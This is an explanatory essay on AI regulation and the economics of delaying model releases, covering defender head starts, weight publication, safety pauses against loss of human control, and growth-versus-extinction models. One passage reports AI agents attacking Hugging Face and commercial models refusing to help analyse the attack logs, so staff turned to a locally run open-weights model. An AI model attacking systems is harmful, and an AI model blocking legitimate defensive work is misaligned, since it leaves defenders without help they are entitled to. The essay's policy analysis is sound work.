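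Amodei wants officials to be wary of how a model will behave, but also to prepare to accept its predictions about whether a drug is toxic. These aims conflict if regulators have to trust AI too early. Both can be sensible, because officials can check the predictions against drugs whose effects they already know. Until the predictions pass such checks, the case for dropping the older tests rests on a forecast about AI by Amodei, who heads a company that sells it.

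Better drug candidates would justify loosening testing requirements somewhat. In the earlier example, if AI raised the share of candidates that work from 10 percent to 50 percent, inert drugs would fall from 20 percent to under 3 percent of those that passed the trial. But Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that trials would still be more than a formality. Trials, especially early-stage ones, also teach researchers about the disease and how the drug acts on it.

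Smaller trials would also find fewer side effects. Amodei points out that researchers can prove a large effect with fewer patients. A drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many, say 750 instead of 3,000. If none of them suffers a given harm, its frequency could still be as high as 1 in 250 by the rule of three, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the larger trial. A very effective drug could therefore go on sale with much less known about its dangers, which would be acceptable for pancreatic cancer but not worth the risk for headaches.

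External harm would be a better dividing line than Amodei's, which separates AI itself from the products that AI helps to create. A new vaccine made from a live virus that could spread from person to person should get a strict review even if AI designed it. A model that only predicts crystal shapes probably doesn't need one.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics suspect that AI companies want rules that would hold back their rivals. When Amodei published his essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that opponents would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Both of Amodei's demands would benefit the company. Strict tests would be harder for newcomers than for Anthropic, which already does much of this testing, and faster drug approval would make AI that designs drugs more valuable.

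President Trump has attacked the proposals for the opposite reason. WLRN reports that he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The same rules cannot both bankrupt the leading companies and secure their dominance, but moderately expensive rules could hurt every company and hurt the newest ones most.

Some details of Anthropic's proposal count against the charge of self-interest. The rules would apply to Anthropic and exempt most potential newcomers. Anthropic (2026) also says that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should keep their powers unless Congress passes a strong law. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would have asked for compliance to protect it from lawsuits, and for limits on state powers even without a strong federal law.

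Hassabis's plan is more vulnerable to regulatory capture, whatever his motives. AI companies would provide most of the money, help design the first tests and be able to advertise their status as "Frontier Labs". Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, told TechCentral that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems" while letting governments look busy. He also noted that international financial standards worked because countries faced penalties for ignoring them.

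The FDA also takes money from the companies it regulates, but Congress decides what they have to prove, and the FDA can reject any company's product. An AI standards body would need the same independence. Its funders should not be able to cut its budget after an unwelcome decision, and someone other than the companies should choose the tests and the pass mark.

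## Calculating whether an AI release should be delayed

Delaying an AI model deprives its users of some benefit for a while, and may prevent some harm. Both sides can go into one sum. A delay of d weeks costs users

d × B × (1 − s)

where B is the benefit the model would bring each week and s is the share of it that they can get from other models in the meantime. The delay avoids an expected loss of

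Δp × L × (1 − q)

where L is the size of a possible disaster, Δp is the amount by which the extra weeks reduce the probability that the model causes it, and q is the chance that a rival's model would cause it anyway.

Suppose a company is considering a six-week delay, the minimum Anthropic announced for its pretraining in November. The other numbers are invented. The model would bring $1 billion of benefit a week, and other models can supply half of that. The disaster would cost $1 trillion, and there is a 50 percent chance that a rival's model would cause it anyway. The delay costs 6 × $1 billion × 0.5 = $3 billion. Each percentage point by which it reduces the probability that the company's model causes the disaster avoids an expected loss of 0.01 × $1,000 billion × 0.5 = $5 billion. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts that probability by more than 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 percentage points.

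The approval rule for a single product depends on how risky the product is, but this sum depends on how much of the risk the delay removes. If the model had a 2 percent chance of causing the disaster, six weeks of work would have to remove 30 percent of that risk. If the chance was below 0.6 percent, no amount of testing could justify the delay on these numbers. (The sum already includes the option value of waiting, because Δp counts whatever the company could learn and fix in the extra weeks.)

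A delay can pass this test and still be too long. Suppose the first week of work cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, and each later week cuts it by half as much as the week before. A six-week delay cuts the risk by about 0.98 points in total, which is worth more than the delay costs. But each week costs $0.5 billion, so it is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least 0.1 points. The fourth week cuts it by only 0.06 points, so the company should stop after three weeks, for a net gain of $2.9 billion instead of the $1.9 billion from six weeks.

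### Which input decides the answer

The table changes one input at a time and gives the cut in probability, in percentage points, that would justify the delay. In the original example, the cut is 0.6 percentage points.

| Input | Low value | Cut needed | High value | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of delay, d | 2 weeks | 0.2 | 12 weeks | 1.2 |
| Weekly benefit, B | $0.2 billion | 0.12 | $5 billion | 3 |
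| Share available from other models, s | 10% | 1.08 | 90% | 0.12 |
| Size of the disaster, L | $100 billion | 6 | $10 trillion | 0.06 |
| Chance that a rival causes it anyway, q | 10% | 0.33 | 90% | 3 |

The size of the disaster matters most, because plausible values differ so much. The economist Charles Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so $1 trillion is equivalent to 100,000 deaths. An attack on a few hospitals would do far less damage than that, and an engineered pandemic could do far more. The actual cut in probability, Δp, is just as uncertain, but a company has much better information about B and d.

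Strong competition does not by itself favour an early release, because a rival's model that is good enough for customers is often good enough for criminals too, so s and q tend to rise together. If they are equal, they cancel out, and the delay has to cut the probability by 0.6 points whether both are 10 percent or 90 percent. Competition favours an early release if criminals can switch to another model more easily than ordinary users can. The necessary cut is 3 points if q is 90 percent and s is 50 percent, but 0.12 points if the two figures are reversed.

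A company deciding for itself will tend to choose too short a delay, because it would suffer little of the harm from a disaster and it counts sales lost to rivals as a cost of waiting, even if the rivals' models would serve users almost as well.

### Giving defenders the model first

This calculation assumes that everyone waits equally long. But a company can give the people who protect software early access to a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to calculate how long that head start should last.

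In their three-player game, a lab first announces how many weeks it will keep a new AI model from the public. A defender and an attacker then race over one to three software flaws for 48 weeks, and each can attempt one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The patch then takes nine weeks to reach all users. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Once the defender ships a patch, the attacker can also work backwards from it to an exploit.

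The attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. The lab wants to limit that damage, but it also counts the defender's running costs and a penalty of 0.05 for each week of delay. On the same scale, exploiting a completely unpatched flaw does 1 unit of damage a week.

The attacker's advantage is having fewer steps. By the paper's estimates, an attacker using Mythos would succeed in writing an exploit in 26 percent of weekly attempts, which takes 1 ÷ 0.26 = 3.8 weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, and ignoring the route through the patch, gives these average times:

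| Who has Mythos | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (both use the older Claude Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving Mythos to both sides makes both faster, but the attacker stays ahead, as it does when neither side has the model. On average, the defender ships first only if the attacker has to wait for the new model.

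With two flaws, the best head start for Mythos was 24 weeks. It reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with releasing the model to everybody at once. The defender gained 3.48 units, and the delay caused a loss of 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 units.

Landolt and colleagues then varied the success rates at random, 150 times for each of four past changes of AI model. Some head start was better than none in 80 to 95 percent of the trials. The best length is much less certain. For Mythos, the best head start was 12 weeks with one flaw instead of two. The best length also depends on the weekly cost of delay, for which they had no public data. If that cost were 0.15 instead of 0.05, a 24-week head start would cost 3.6 units, more than the defender would gain.

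The game also leaves out other AI companies, so in effect q is zero. This is a serious omission for a 24-week delay because the median leading model has stayed in front for only about seven weeks. Attackers may also gain unauthorised access to a model, as one group did on the day Anthropic announced Mythos. The case for giving defenders some head start is therefore much stronger than the case for giving them 24 weeks.

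### Publishing a model's weights

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares ways of releasing a model that is useful for both attack and defence. Its analysis centres on attackers who can get a similar model elsewhere. It considers three groups besides the lab. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can steal a model or find a substitute. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are scattered across many organisations, often with little money.

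A planner chooses one of four policies:

- Keep the model on computers that the company controls.
- Give it to selected defenders first, then publish the weights.
- Publish the weights at once, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- Publish them at once with minimal restrictions.

The planner tries to maximize total benefit minus harm, with later years counting for less. Publishing the weights also adds a one-time penalty, because nobody can recall them afterward.

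Commey assumes that, if the company withholds the weights, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute and defenders take 1.43 years. The share of a group that still has no substitute after t years is

e^(−λt)

where λ is 1 divided by the average wait. After one year, 39 percent of the sophisticated attackers would still be without one, compared with 50 percent of the defenders. Withholding the weights would therefore hold back more of the people it was meant to help. But opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes, so publishing would give them nearly all of the model's abilities.

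Something similar happened to Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Its staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse records of the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a model with published weights that they ran on their own computers. This single incident doesn't show how often safeguards obstruct defenders.

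A head start helps only if defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the company publishes the weights. The chance of that is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where τ is the length of the head start in years, λ applies to the sophisticated attackers and μ is 1 divided by the average time defenders need. Commey assumes that they need about five months. The 168-day head start from *The Oracle's Gambit* would then succeed 58 percent of the time, and even an endless one would succeed only 72 percent of the time. If defenders needed two years and attackers could find a substitute in three months, a one-year head start would succeed 11 percent of the time.

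With the starting values, a head start of 1.72 years followed by publication scored best, at −1.067. Publishing at once with safeguards scored slightly worse, at −1.112. Keeping the model on the company's computers scored −1.459, and publishing with minimal restrictions scored −1.955. Commey warns against treating the 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed.

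The ranking changed often when Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, the head start in 31 percent, company control in 18 percent and minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These percentages depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Company control was best in 8 percent of cases with a narrow range of values and in 32 percent with a wide one. It was best in 2.5 percent of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38 percent when it was in the highest.

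These results are too unstable to support a general policy of publishing or withholding weights. But they are a good reason to ask anyone who wants to withhold a model to say who the decision would delay, and for how long.

### When a pause for safety research helps most

A company can also use a delay to make its later models safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies when such a delay should start. In the paper's model, a single lab follows a regulator's rules as it divides its computing power among serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research. The regulator wants to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe, defined as humans permanently losing control of AI. It also wants no stage of development to arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival cannot take the lead.

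The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start reduces that chance to 40 percent. Gan took these figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and used the 40 percent to work out how productive safety research must be. Gan therefore assumed the benefit of that pause rather than calculating it.

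Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, H, which corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 percent is a hazard of 1.386. The value of pausing for another month is roughly

m × A − w

where A is the hazard still ahead, m is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the hazard of running the current AI model for that month. At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. Later on, the current model is more dangerous and less of the danger is still ahead, so a month is worth less. From about month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good.

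Pausing at the start is therefore best. If the lab also moved the computing power it had been using for stronger models to safety research, a 12-month pause then would reduce the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Delaying the pause helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings become less useful as the models change. If productivity tripled over the period and half of the early knowledge was lost, the best pause would start after nine months and leave a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

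Keeping every single month safe is much harder. Without safety research, the final AI model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator's monthly limit allows, so research has to halve the danger almost six times. Even if the lab used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 months of permitted delay, so if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both the safety limit and the deadline.

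One plan that can meet both is to spend a year entirely on safety research and then follow the original development schedule. Computing power would have quadrupled by then, so the lab could do its original research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The plan works if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, the risk of catastrophe would be 8 percent. Customers would get nothing for the first two and a half years, and over five years they would lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise have received.

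Slowing down can also backfire. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting the computing power for stronger models to 7.7 percent raises the risk by about five percentage points, because people spend longer exposed to each dangerous model.

Many experts would consider 75 percent far too high an estimate of the risk. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent and safety research were just as productive, the pause that reduced the risk from 75 to 40 percent would reduce it from 10 to about 4 percent. That would still be a large benefit, but the result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

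### Where the numbers come from

| | Measured | Based on judgement | Chosen for illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landolt and colleagues | Time to fix known flaws, 63 days on average | Success rate of each step | Cost of delay, number of flaws |
| Commey | None | None | All inputs |
| Gan | Past growth in computing power | Risk at full speed, effect of a pause, length of the deadline | How the lab divides its computing power |

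To get the success rates, Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert, who read test results for each AI model and estimated how often that model would succeed. This is a reasonable way to get a first guess, but five experts played by one AI model may all make the same mistake.

The best measurement for s and q comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, as Commey reports. In July 2026 the institute found that the leading models with published weights were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A six-week delay is much shorter than the 2026 gap, so published weights alone probably would not make it pointless, but a six-month delay might be too long.

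The gap measures when a comparable model becomes available, but a given attacker or defender may not be able to use that model until much later. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July, but recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips.

No comparable measurement of Δp exists. A company can count the faults it fixes during a delay, but nobody knows how much each fix reduces the chance of a disaster.

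### Growth against the risk of extinction

If the disaster could kill everyone, almost any useful delay seems worthwhile. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. With the other numbers from the example, a six-week delay would be worthwhile if it cut the probability of losing all those lives by 1 in 570,000. But the benefits of AI could also be far greater than $1 billion a week.

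Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares the two extremes. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent risk of human extinction. Society should keep using it as long as

δ × v < g

where δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. An American's year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. The expected loss is 1 percent of 6, or 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. So society should start using AI, and stop when v reaches 10.

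How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Under the common assumption that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the value of life rises slowly, and society should use AI for 40 years. People would become 55 times richer if they survived, but the total risk of extinction would be 33 percent.

Another common assumption is that each doubling of income adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before. The value of life then rises quickly, so society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. On Jones's scale, where death counts as 0, a person's wellbeing is 6 today and could never exceed 7, however rich people became. Even unlimited wealth would therefore not justify more than a 1 in 7 chance of extinction.

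If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the expected loss is 12 percent of a year's consumption, and society should not use the technology at all under either assumption.

Longer lives could justify a larger risk, because extra years of life do not lose value in the same way as extra consumption. If AI doubled everyone's remaining lifespan, a person who cared only about their expected years of life would accept up to a 50 percent chance of dying immediately. Poorer people also gain more from growth, so they might reasonably accept a risk that richer people would refuse, although a catastrophe would kill both groups regardless of who made the decision.

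This simple model shows that even enormous economic benefits may not justify a fairly small risk of extinction. It cannot show how long a delay should last, because it assumes that the only choice is how much to use AI and that waiting does not reduce the yearly risk.

### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

Jones calls the 1 and 2 percent risks "completely made up", yet the difference between them can determine whether society should use AI for 40 years or not at all. Critics can reasonably object that a formula that depends so heavily on a guess only makes the guess look scientific. A company that wants to release its model can also choose a Δp small enough to justify the release.

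But every release decision implies an estimate of how much a delay would reduce the risk. In the six-week example, a company that releases immediately is acting as if the delay would cut the risk by less than 0.6 percentage points, and a company that waits is acting as if it would cut the risk by more. A company that refuses to name a figure still makes this judgement, and makes it harder for others to challenge.

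This reply shows that the decision depends on a probability, but we may not know what that probability is. It is safer to use a range of estimates and see whether the answer changes. Jones's 2025 paper does this for spending on AI safety, varying the risk of extinction over the next decade or so from 0 to 2 percent and the share of that risk that spending could remove from 0 to 100 percent. In most cases, it is worth spending at least 1 percent of national income a year to reduce the risk, even if future generations are given no weight. Jones told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that he could not say exactly how much to spend, but that it was far more than anyone spends now.

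The same approach can settle some decisions about delays. If plausible estimates of Δp run from 1 to 5 percentage points, the company in the example should wait, and if they run from 0.01 to 0.3, it should release the model. If they run from 0.1 to 3, the calculation doesn't settle the question, and the company needs better evidence about what a delay would achieve. For example, it could have testers try the same attacks before and after two weeks of work on the safeguards. This would show whether the extra time was making the attacks harder, although it would not give the probability of a disaster.
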